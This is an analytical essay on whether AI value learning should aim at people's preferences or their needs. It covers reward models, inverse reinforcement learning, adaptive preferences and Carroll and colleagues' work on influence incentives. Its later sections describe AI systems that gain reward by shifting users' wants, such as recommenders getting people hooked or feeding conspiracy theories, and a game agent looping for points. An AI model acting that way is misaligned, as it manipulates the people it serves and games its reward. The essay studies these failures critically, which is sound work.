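# Should AI systems learn what people need or what people prefer?

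## Preferences, interests and needs as things to learn

In value learning, an AI system infers what to aim at from evidence about people, instead of being given a goal that a programmer wrote by hand. Most of the evidence developers use concerns preferences: what people say they want, which of two answers they rate higher, what they click on and how long they stay. Critics point out that people adapt their wants to their circumstances, that people often want what harms them, and that the training can change the wants it draws on. Some of these critics think the system should aim at needs instead. A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm or to function well, whether or not the person wants it.

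Developers turned to learned goals because hand-written ones go wrong. Much of AI uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a system that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners for points. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but it ran up a high score by driving in circles and never finished. Finishing a race is at least easy to define, but nobody can write down a formula for a good conversation, so chatbot developers ask people to judge conversations and train the system on the judgements.

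Suppose someone has moved to a new city, knows nobody there and is lonely. They spend three hours every night talking with a companion chatbot, a conversational AI system sold as company, and say they want the talks to be longer. This request is a stated preference. The three hours they already spend are a revealed preference, which an observer infers from behaviour. Their informed preference, what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, may differ from both. The underlying need is presumably for company, and the chatbot is a possible satisfier of that need, as bread is of the need for food.

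### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors could also call the clips equal or impossible to compare, and they typically answered in three to five seconds. The researchers used these answers to train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the robot to behave in ways that scored highly, while contractors compared new clips of its behaviour. The backflip took about an hour of human time.

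A comparison is not a score, so the method needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule:

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

The chance that a person picks option c grows exponentially with its utility U(c), which is how good that person considers the option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "rationality parameter" for β, which sets how strongly utility affects the choice. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity they always take the better option. Christiano and colleagues fixed β at 1 and replaced utility with a learned reward summed over the clip. They compared this to the Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

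Suppose the companion chatbot has two possible replies at eleven at night. Reply A opens a new topic. Reply B says goodnight and mentions a choir that meets on Tuesdays. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%, with β = 1 and about 95% with β = 3.

Training runs this calculation in reverse, adjusting the scores to fit the human choices. The scores start out arbitrary, and the penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose 90 of 100 raters pick A. If the gap between the scores is 1, the average penalty is 0.41 per choice. The average is lowest, at 0.33, when the gap is 2.2, the logarithm of 90/10, so training ends there. The chatbot is trained to score well on this model, so it learns to open new topics at eleven at night.

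Only the difference between the two scores affects the predicted choice, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Choices alone also cannot separate β from U, because a careful rater with a mild preference can produce the same pattern as a careless rater with a strong one. The data also leave out the reasons for a choice. One rater may pick A because it is kind, another because it is flattering, and a third because they dread the silence afterwards, but all three choices are recorded identically.

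Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so their model's predictions never go above 95%. This allows for random errors but not systematic ones. If most raters lean towards flattery, collecting more data will not cancel out that bias, and the reward model will treat flattery as something people value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general point that people depart from good choices in systematic ways, which a model of noisy rationality cannot account for.

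*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the later training of language models into three kinds. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. Preference tuning mostly shapes style, including the warm and engaging manner users now expect. The dispute over preferences therefore matters a great deal for a companion chatbot, where manner is most of the product, but little for a system that proves theorems.

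Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour instead of ratings. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour or its policy (its rule for choosing actions). The learner records situations and actions, works out how an agent would act under various possible rewards, and looks for a reward that would explain the recorded actions. There are always many such rewards, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three sources of this ambiguity. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, rescaling a reward leaves behaviour unchanged, and two substantively different rewards may both fit everything the agent has done so far.

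A newcomer who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night may value talking to it, or may value company and have no other source of it. Both explanations fit the usage record, so the record can't distinguish them until other company becomes available, such as a visit from a neighbour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that an AI system learning from behaviour must also assume some link between what people value and what they do. It can't get that link from the behaviour itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an extreme result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people act to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

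### Six possible targets

These methods address how a system might learn, but not what it should learn. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, calls these the technical and normative parts of the alignment problem. He distinguishes six targets for the normative part, and the table applies them to the newcomer.

| Target | What the system follows | What the companion chatbot would do |
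|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The person's words, taken literally | Make every talk longer, even on the night before an early shift |
| Expressed intentions | What the person meant by the words | Take the request as a wish for better evenings; talk longer on most nights, and stop when the person is plainly tired |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Treat three hours a night as the thing to supply, and favour whatever keeps the talk going |
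| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Estimate what they would ask for if they knew how such evenings affect their sleep, mood and chances of meeting people |
| Interests or well-being | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | Support sleep, health and friendships, even if the talks get shorter |
| Values | What the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Apply principles, for instance honesty about being a machine and respect for the person's own decisions |

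Gabriel considers what goes wrong with each option on the list. A system that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for but didn't want, as happened to King Midas. Following intentions is better, but people can form them on bad information, and a fast-moving system will meet situations for which its user has formed no intention. Revealed preferences are practical to use because the data are plentiful, economists have studied them for a long time, and the system can respond without waiting for orders. But they are informative only about choices that people face. How the newcomer spends their evenings is no evidence of what they would do with a circle of friends, because they have never had that choice in this city.

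His deeper complaint is that revealed preferences have no obvious authority. People choose things that hurt them because they are ignorant, addicted or give little weight to the future. Some have preferences about how other people should live, or wish others harm. Preferences also adapt to deprivation, so people with few prospects may come to want less. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) add, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, that a firm that wants a winning product has reason to over-optimise for what users like, and may profit from making them dependent on one assistant. For the maker of the companion chatbot, giving users what they choose is nearly the same as keeping them using it.

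Informed preferences repair errors of fact and reasoning, but somebody has to design the filter that corrects for those errors in the data. Gabriel also draws on Hume to point out that full information and flawless means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a self-destructive one. The newcomer might read every study of loneliness, think it over calmly and still prefer the chatbot to the choir. A system that follows informed preferences would then help them stay in, while one that follows their interests might not. This is the clearest difference between the two targets.

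Needs are one kind of interest. For Gabriel, an interest-based system aims at whatever meets human needs, and also at whatever else helps a life go well or a person flourish. A better view from the flat may be in the newcomer's interest, but it is not a need, because they will come to no serious harm without it. The goods he finds in the most widespread accounts of well-being look more like needs. They include food, a home, good health, safety, schooling, ties with other people, self-respect and the freedom to run one's own life. Philosophers disagree about which of these are needs and how to decide.

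A system that aimed at the newcomer's needs would try to secure company for them, and would treat nightly talks with a chatbot as one way, perhaps a poor one, of doing so. It would not automatically cut the talks short, because for someone who knows nobody, tonight's conversation may be the only company available. If the talks shrank over a month because the newcomer had started seeing people, the system would count that as success, whereas a system that maximised hours of conversation would count it as a loss.

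Gabriel thinks interests alone are not enough, partly because something can be in a person's interest without being permissible. He settles on principles that people who disagree about morality could each accept as fair.

### What alignment researchers have aimed at

Researchers have had these options for several years, and most have chosen the same one. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four highly cited papers on training from human feedback, including the one by Christiano and colleagues. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, and kept the 94 that deal centrally with values. Two annotators then read each of the 94 with thirteen questions to answer.

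They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by "values", and 91% do not say whose values they mean. Preferences stand in for values in 82%, while 9% start from principles. Some form of utility maximisation is used in 87%, which turns alignment into pursuing a high score. Ouyang and colleagues, whose paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions was one of the four starting papers, were more candid than most. They wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

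One of the two headline figures is more reliable than the other. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement between annotators of around 85%, but the question-by-question figures in their table average about 70%. Annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper works with preferences or with principles, with a kappa of 0.47 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value at all, with a kappa of only 0.22. They agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing, which is too low to put much trust in the finding that 53% of papers treat values as static.

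The sampling also biases the result, because all four starting papers are about learning from human judgements and papers that cite them will tend to be too. The 82% is best applied to that branch of alignment research, which produced today's chatbots, and not to the whole field. Other reviewers have noticed something similar, though they haven't counted it in the same way. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, observes that alignment strategies tend to assume that a machine aligned with preferences is also aligned with values. *Understanding the process of human AI value alignment*, a separate review of 172 papers, opens with the complaint that people use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely.

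Some developers name interests as their aim. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, a formula that appears repeatedly in Smart and colleagues' sample. Gabriel and colleagues interpret this framework as ultimately concerned with human interests, but object that it leaves "interest" undefined. They add that a person's wishes can conflict with their long-term health, so the assistant needs some way to decide between them. The training data used with the formula still consist of people's choices between pairs of answers, so the assistant learns from preferences even though interests are the stated aim.

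### Two questions that come apart

A system that aims at people's interests or needs can still use their preferences as evidence. A doctor who asks where it hurts similarly treats the patient's report as evidence about health, without supposing that health consists in what the patient reports. Any such system will rely heavily on preferences, since people know a good deal about their own lives. The dispute is over whether satisfying preferences should be the system's goal.

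Whether preferences are a distorted target is a separate question from whether needs are a better one. Calling a preference distorted means comparing it with some standard, but that standard doesn't have to be a need. If the newcomer's request for longer talks differs from what they would want after a month's reflection, the obvious remedy is to ask them again in a month, or to estimate what they would say. Either way, the system still learns a preference, though a more considered one.

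Several critics of preferences propose a target other than needs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject what they call the "preferentist" approach. They doubt that preferences capture human values, that rationality consists in maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that AI systems should aim to satisfy them. They propose instead that a system follow normative standards for its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. On their view, the makers of the companion chatbot should ask what a good companion may and may not do. The newcomer's needs would presumably come up in that negotiation, but they would not be the target.

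The work of Smart and colleagues is even harder to use in defence of needs. They want alignment researchers to learn from anthropology and to treat values as something people construct in particular social and cultural settings. They are wary of psychological theories that posit a fixed set of basic values common to all cultures. A short list of universal needs invites much the same suspicion, so anyone who proposes one must support it with evidence about people in very different places. Showing that preferences mislead does not provide that evidence. Nor does it show that a machine could recognise a need the person has not mentioned, or that anyone has the right to act on that need against the person's wishes.

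## How wants adapt to what people can get

The newcomer who asks for longer talks with a chatbot came to want them only after some weeks of evenings in the city with nobody else to talk to. Some wants form in ways that make them poor guides to what would do a person good, so anyone who trains a system on people's wants has reason to ask how those wants formed.

### Wants as learned means

Some people who work on AI alignment favour an account that starts from a few inborn signals. Evolutionarily older parts of the brain register things like pain, hunger and fear, and label what is going on as good or bad. They recognise only crude patterns, such as a dark shape that scuttles like a spider. The cortex learns to predict when the labels will come and plans how to get more of the good ones. On this account, people come to want things like a promotion or a tidy kitchen because their brains have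 linked them, over a lifetime, with the inborn signals.

A link like this is a prediction, so it can be wrong. A deliberately silly example from an internet forum describes someone who feels generally unsafe. Their brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety, and it predicts that enough cheesecake would finally make them feel safe. They are unaware of this prediction and notice only that they want as much cheesecake as possible, and they have elaborate theories about why that would be good. An AI system correctly infers this want and fills the world with cheesecake, but the person feels no safer, and their theories begin to seem hollow.

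The person needs safety, and cheesecake is a satisfier that doesn't work. The system read the preference correctly, and asking more questions about cheesecake would have produced the same answer. Informed preferences are a better guide in principle, since the person would presumably drop the wish if they knew that cheesecake would not help. But neither the person nor the system knew this about the person's mind.

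Experience often fails to correct such mistakes because, on this account, the circuits that produce emotions get most of their information about the world from the cortex. Someone who expects to be frightened at a party becomes frightened, and takes the fright as proof that parties are frightening. Habits of thought can last for decades this way.

This account is a sketch, not an established theory of motivation, and people who accept it disagree about what it implies. Some think a system that records only conscious wishes captures people's strategies but misses the values behind them. Others reply that their conscious aims are the ones they care about, however those aims arose, and that neuroscience can't determine which aims a system should serve. The reply has some force, since a person who took up mathematics because a teacher praised them may now love it, and the praise doesn't make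 that love a mistake. We can call the wish for cheesecake a mistake because the cheesecake didn't bring safety, but only if we have already decided that safety was the point.

### Sour grapes

Wants also change when people cannot get something. The social theorist Jon Elster gave the standard analysis of this in an essay for Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A planner who cares only about satisfying wants would have to say that the fox loses nothing if someone fences off the vine, because he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so it seems odd to use his indifference to justify the fence.

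Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. Wanting many things one can't have is hard to live with, and people ease the strain by coming to value those things less. This happens, as Elster puts it, "behind my back", without the fox deciding to think less of the grapes.

Manipulation and wishful thinking can both look like people adapting their wants to what they can get. In manipulation, somebody else causes the want. Elster thinks that subjects who ask for little usually adapt for their own relief, not because their rulers arranged it, even though the rulers benefit. In wishful thinking, people misjudge the facts. An employee who misses a promotion and says "they're afraid of my ability" has a false belief, whereas one who says the job wasn't worth having has changed what they want.

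Learning is harder to separate from adaptation. Elster discusses a farm labourer who prefers the countryside, moves to the city for work and ends up preferring the city. He may have found out what city life is like, or he may have just got used to it. The test is to send him back to the countryside. His old preference should return if he only got used to the city, but not if he learned something about it. Elster admits that the test is rough, because an addiction can also persist after the move back. A value-learning system that has observed someone in only one situation can't run this test.

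The hardest case is what Elster calls character planning. A Stoic or a Buddhist who sees that something is unattainable may set out to stop wanting it. Elster doesn't object to this, and even counts it as a kind of freedom. The planner acts on a desire about their own desires, while the fox in the sour grapes fable acts on something more like a drive. Unplanned adaptation also tends to overshoot, so that people ask for even less than they could get. It usually works by devaluing what is out of reach, whereas a planner tries to think better of what is available. A man in an imperfect marriage might dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he might cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him.

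Elster also proposes, quite tentatively, a formal check. A person faces one set of options, S₁, and later another, S₂. Write x P₁ y when they strictly prefer x to y while facing S₁, and x P₂ y when they do so while facing S₂. Their preferences fail the check if, for any x and y,

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

New circumstances may make a person indifferent between things they used to rank, or lead them to draw new distinctions, but they should not reverse a ranking. If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries, losing the grapes gives him no reason to switch. Elster's example of a reversal is someone who, while free, ranks being a free civilian first, being a prisoner in a concentration camp second, and being a guard there last. Inside the camp, the same person ranks being a guard first, being free second, and being a prisoner last.

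The check needs rankings from both situations, including rankings of things the person cannot currently have, and few datasets contain those. It would also flag some preferences that changed through learning, since experience can reverse a ranking too, so one would have to combine it with the labourer's return journey. Elster also has a simpler test, which is whether the person could do otherwise and knows it. If the newcomer has friends to call and still opens the chatbot, lack of company cannot have produced the preference. Elster concedes that nobody can tell from preferences alone whether they are adaptive. One has to look at how they formed, and a reward model trained on comparisons has no record of that.

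Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never successfully distinguishes the fox's adaptation from the Stoic's character planning. Elster calls adaptation a causal process, but character planning is one too. He also calls adaptation unconscious, but hunger and sleepiness arise unconsciously and nobody objects to them for that reason. He attributes adaptation to drives and character planning to desires about desires, but the philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a case that doesn't fit. A wife brought up to think she should be obedient wants not to want to leave the dishes, and this higher-order desire may suppress her reluctance to do them without her noticing. That looks like adaptation, although a desire about desires causes it.

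Colburn's own proposal is that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person cannot be aware of the true explanation for the preference. The fox can hardly tell himself "I find the grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour, whereas the Stoic knows why they gave up wanting something. The proposal also correctly excludes hunger, since people who know why they are hungry stay hungry. But it makes adaptation very hard to detect by asking people, because they can't give the true explanation.

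Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks at the outcome instead, arguing that a planner ends up with a coherent set of preferences and the fox does not. This criterion would suit an AI system better, because it can test choices for coherence. But I would not expect the test to detect many adapted wants among people who have had few options since childhood, because they have had years to bring their other wants into line.

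### Contentment among the deprived

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987) describes people who have been deprived for most of their lives and are so used to inequality that they accept it as legitimate. Because they see no prospect of change, they learn to enjoy small mercies and limit their desires to what seems feasible, which at least spares them disappointment. Measuring their lives by happiness or satisfied desires therefore misses much of their deprivation. Sen insists that an underfed and overworked person is deeply deprived even if they feel content.

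Much of Sen's evidence concerns women in India. Observers had reported that a typical rural woman, asked about her own welfare, would either not understand the question or answer it for her whole family. Some concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply there. Sen replies that illness and undernourishment are bad for a woman whether or not she thinks in terms of her own welfare. He cites the ratio of women to men, which was about 106 to 100 in Europe and North America but about 93 to 100 in India. With the average African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. Survival figures don't depend on anyone's aspirations, so they are a useful check on what people say about their own lives.

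The best-known comparison of the two comes from a 1944 health survey at Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen took this as a sign that the widows had learned not to notice or mention poor health. The answers alone can't establish that, since widows and widowers may have differed in age or in how ill they were. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) found only one published article that had tested Sen's view on Indian household data. In later surveys, as Sen would expect, people in Kerala, where women have done comparatively well, report far more illness than the national average, and people in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh report far less. But this could also be because people who see doctors more often learn of more illnesses.

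Satisfaction can also fall as prospects improve. Elster cites a classic study of American soldiers, which found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The usual explanation is that frequent promotions raised excessive hopes, but Elster suggests that soldiers with a real chance of promotion stopped suppressing their wish for it. He imagines the Industrial Revolution having the same effect, with wants rising faster than incomes. If so, total satisfaction would have been higher before industrialisation. Elster thinks it would sometimes be wrong to conclude that the earlier world was better, because people had gained wants that were more truly their own. An AI system trained to raise satisfaction scores would have the same bias towards people who expect little.

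Sen still considers perceptions important, because they affect how members of a household bargain over food, work and money. A woman who attaches little value to her own well-being will tend to get less, and her low expectations then help to keep her options narrow. He quotes research by Maria Mies on lace makers in Narsapur, who worked at home for a world market but thought of their work as a spare-time activity, which weakened their position in asking for a fair wage. He also separates a person's well-being from their goals as an agent. A mother who knowingly puts her children first may be pursuing such a goal, rather than adapting her wants to what she can get.

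The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes a stronger claim, which Ingrid Robeyns summarises in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Nussbaum lists capabilities, which are things that every person should be able to do or be. She calls people's preferences adaptive when they do not want an item on the list and injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want. A woman who has never considered working outside the home because no woman she knows has done so might have such a preference. Nussbaum needs her list to identify the preference as adaptive, whereas Elster could do so without any view about which options are good for the woman.

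### Schooling or cash

A made-up case shows what adaptation would do to a value learner. An AI system runs a support scheme that can give a family either a school place for a teenager or the cost of the place in cash. In a deprived group, 30% of families choose schooling. In a secure group, 80% do. The system fits the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so the gap between the utility of schooling and the utility of cash is the logarithm of the odds:

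Deprived group: ln(0.30 / 0.70) ≈ −0.85

Secure group: ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ +1.39

If the system gives each group its higher-utility option, every deprived family gets cash, including the 30% who asked for a school place, and every secure family gets a school place. If it hands out school places in proportion to each group's choices, the deprived group gets 30 per hundred families and the secure group gets 80. Either way, it offers fewer school places to the people who have had least. This happens even though the system has fitted the choices perfectly, and a different β would not help. Setting β = 2 shrinks the utility gaps to −0.42 and +0.69, but neither changes sign.

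Deprived families may take the cash because they have learned not to hope for much from school. But a family that is behind on the rent has good reason to take the cash even if it values education highly. With invented utilities, both explanations produce the same gap.

| Families | Utility of schooling | Utility of cash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 3.00 | 1.61 | +1.39 |
| Deprived, if they have given up on school | 0.76 | 1.61 | −0.85 |
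| Deprived, if they are short of money | 3.00 | 3.85 | −0.85 |

The choices determine only the last column, yet the two explanations call for different help. Families that have given up on school might benefit from visiting one or meeting someone like them who finished. If the problem is money, they need money, and a system that overrode their choice for the sake of education could get them evicted. Serene Khader, a philosopher who has studied adaptive preferences among poor women, warns against "psychologizing structural constraints", or treating a lack of options as a state of mind.

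As an experiment, the scheme could replace the teenager's lost wages and let the families choose again. If the share choosing schooling rose immediately from 30% to nearly 80%, a lack of money would explain most of the difference. If the share barely changed, resignation would look more likely, although bad local schools or prejudiced employers could have the same effect. A slow rise over several years would be hard to interpret, because families with more security may also start to hope for more.

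According to the LibreTexts chapter, Tania Burchardt used the 1970 British Cohort Study to show that, among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and experience of inequality strongly influenced whether they stayed. Burchardt considers such a systematic link unjust, and Robeyns agrees. Their view is fairly plausible even if many of the teenagers chose sensibly, because the injustice may lie in the options they had. The result is weaker evidence that the teenagers' wants had adapted to their circumstances, since someone who could stay at school might leave because their family needs another wage. David Clark reviewed the evidence in development studies and found only limited support for the adaptation argument, and he thought that this evidence could be hard to interpret.

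### Does adaptation make a preference bad?

Everyone adapts to some extent. A runner whose knees give out may take up swimming and come to love it, and most people would call that sensible. Some philosophers therefore argue that adaptive preferences are often fully rational, and propose that people judge for themselves which of their own are good. If the swimmer learns how the preference came about and still endorses it, it counts as good. This test respects people's judgement about their own lives, and a system could apply it by explaining how a preference formed and asking whether the person still endorses it. But the test has trouble with Friedman's wife, who would endorse her obedience on reflection because her upbringing shaped the standards she reflects with.

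The argument is harder to apply to disability. Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they would not want to be non-disabled. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, argues that outsiders who explain this away as adaptation assume what they should prove, that disability is bad for people. Disabled people's contentment and that of Sen's deprived women may well have formed in similar ways. People who discount one and accept the other do so because they judge that only one of the conditions is harmful.

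Dale Dorsey goes further and calls adaptive preferences a red herring. In his view, adaptation is not what makes a preference suspect. A smoker posted to a remote station without tobacco might lose the taste for it by the same process as Elster's fox. The smoker would be better off, and few people would want to restore the craving.

Elster and Colburn could answer that the smoker has still lost something, because the smoker did not decide to change. This complaint is coherent and doesn't require a theory of what is good for people. But it is about autonomy, so it would apply equally to a preference for broccoli that changed in the same way. It can't explain why the deprived families' lack of interest in school should worry anyone more than the smoker's lack of interest in tobacco.

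Khader accepts this and puts the theory of the good into her definition. She counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, formed in circumstances that were bad for that flourishing, and would not have formed in better ones. The preferences of the families who have given up on school probably meet all three criteria, if education is part of basic flourishing. Those of the families who need the rent do not, because these families would choose school as soon as they could afford it and their choice protects something just as basic. The contented disabled person's preferences may not be adaptive either, because they may be consistent with basic flourishing. Khader keeps her idea of flourishing vague and limited to basics, where she thinks people from different cultures agree most.

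Gabriel's point that choices are informative only about the options people face doesn't depend on a theory of flourishing. The deprived families' choices are little evidence of what they would want if the rent were paid and a good school were nearby, so a system shouldn't treat −0.85 as a lasting fact about them. Data on choices made with wider options would correct that mistake. But anyone who says the families should have schooling even if they would still turn it down under good conditions must believe that schooling is good for them whether or not they want it, and the adaptation argument doesn't show that.

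Khader is also cautious about what to do once someone suspects adaptation. She wants practitioners to talk with the people concerned, first to learn how the preference affects their lives and then to decide with them what to do. In the schooling case, someone would ask the families what the cash is for. Some would mention the rent, and others might say that school was never for people like them, but neither reason appears in the record of their choices.

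## How a learning system changes the preferences it learns from

People's wants adapt to their circumstances, and a chatbot is a large part of the circumstances of someone who talks to it for three hours a night. Suppose its makers train it on how satisfied that person is with each evening. The chatbot can score well by holding better conversations, but it can also score well if the person gradually stops wanting anything a chatbot can't give. The second possibility is an influence incentive, a reward that a system can gain by changing what people want instead of serving what they already want. Nobody has to plan this, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

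### A model in which wants can move

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a reward function R. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total of R over some number of steps, called the horizon. R represents what a person wants, and keeping it fixed assumes that those wants never change.

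Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, is

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each state θ includes whatever affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action a can change the person's cognitive state from θ to θ′ as well as the state of the world from s to s′.

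In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He starts out hating them, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. As a sceptic, Bob would want the system never to show him any, even if he became a believer, but as a believer he would want a constant supply, even if he lost his faith. No policy is best by both standards, and they call such cases normatively ambiguous. Adding Bob's current preferences (θ) to the state and leaving the rest of the method unchanged doesn't help, because somebody must still choose which reward function scores each step.

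To tell whether a system influenced Bob, we also need to know how he would have changed without it. The model therefore includes an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. A policy influences a person if their reward function evolves differently than it would have under inaction, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. This baseline is easy to define on paper but much harder to determine for a chatbot that someone already talks to every night.

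### Ten hours of reading or scrolling

Suppose a system fills ten hours of someone's spare time, one hour at a time, with either reading or a social media feed. The person values an hour of reading at 1 and an hour of the feed at 0.6. After one hour of the feed, they value each later hour of it at 3, but still value an hour of reading at 1.

| Wants used for scoring | Ten hours of feed | Ten hours of reading |
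|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | 0.6 + 9 × 3 = 27.6 | 10 |
| The original ones | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 |

The person reacts to the feed the same way in both rows, but the first scoring method favours getting them hooked and the second favours leaving the feed off. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count clicks and other engagement as they happen, so Carroll and colleagues think these systems work roughly like the first row.

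Reading scores higher over one hour, by 1 to 0.6, but the feed scores higher over two, by 3.6 to 2. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it, scoring by current wants favours the change once the horizon is long enough. A low initial score only delays this. If the person loathed the first hour of the feed and scored it at −50, the feed would still have the higher total after 27 hours.

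These sums make the large assumption that a 3 after the change and a 1 before it are on the same scale. A person's current choices don't show how strong their current wants are compared with the ones they had last month, so someone who now clicks three times as eagerly may not have gained three times as much.

### Whose wants should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, none of which works in every case. The table applies all eight to the reading example, assuming that if the system did nothing, the person would keep reading and their wants would not change.

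| Objective | What scores each step | Choice in the example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Wants held at that moment | Feed, 27.6 to 10 | Pays for influence whenever the new wants are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Wants held at the end | Feed, 30 to 10 | Ignores every earlier objection, so influence can pay even over one step |
| Initial reward | Wants held at the start | Reading, 10 to 6 | Locks people into old wants, and can still change them |
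| Natural shifts reward | Wants the person would have had by then under inaction | Reading, 10 to 6 | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current wants, but the system may not alter how wants evolve | Reading | Often leaves little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current wants, one step at a time | Reading, 1 to 0.6 each hour | Misses delayed harm, and makes the system less capable |
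| Privileged reward | One set of wants that the designers judge correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of wants the person could come to have, none of which may rate the plan below inaction | Reading | Often leaves only inaction |

Scoring a system by a person's original wants can reward it for preserving those wants, even though it seems to remove any gain from changing them. If a therapy chatbot is trained on the wishes of a man named Charlie, who at the start endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought, it will encourage those habits even if he would have come to question them. Similarly, if Bob had already been a believer when the developers learned his reward function, the best policy would keep him one and restore his belief whenever he began to doubt. Retraining every few months might not help, because Bob would ask for the same thing again.

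A system that serves a person's original preferences can also end up changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet, which makes him averse to poetry. It then keeps him in that life, even though each step scores −10 by his new preferences.

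Training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final-reward objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may have already persuaded or flattered them. ParetoUD is the objective furthest from this. In the reading example, each hour of the feed lowers a plan's score by 0.4 under the person's original preferences, so any plan that includes the feed fails. In Bob's case, too, only inaction passes, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers who get such a result should ask whether to build the system at all.

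Shortening the horizon is probably the simplest remedy. It works in the reading example, where a system that looks one hour ahead picks reading every time, and it rules out any manipulation that takes longer than the horizon to carry out. But it makes problems like clickbait worse. Clickbait raises clicks immediately but lowers trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly because of this.

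### Simulated users

The model shows when a system would benefit from influencing its users, but not whether ordinary training would teach it to do so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and at first the preferences all cluster near 130°. The users adapt rather like Elster's fox. At each step they shift towards preferences they expect the system to satisfy, while trying not to do too badly by their current ones. Users whose preferences lie in some parts of the circle also choose more predictably, which makes them easier to serve.

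The researchers scored each policy by how well it matched the users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Random recommendations stood in for having no recommender.

| Policy | Current wants | Initial wants | Wants under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
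| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised for shifting wants | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy moved users into one region of the circle. It served users best when judged by their current preferences, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted policy moved users in the same direction, but less far.

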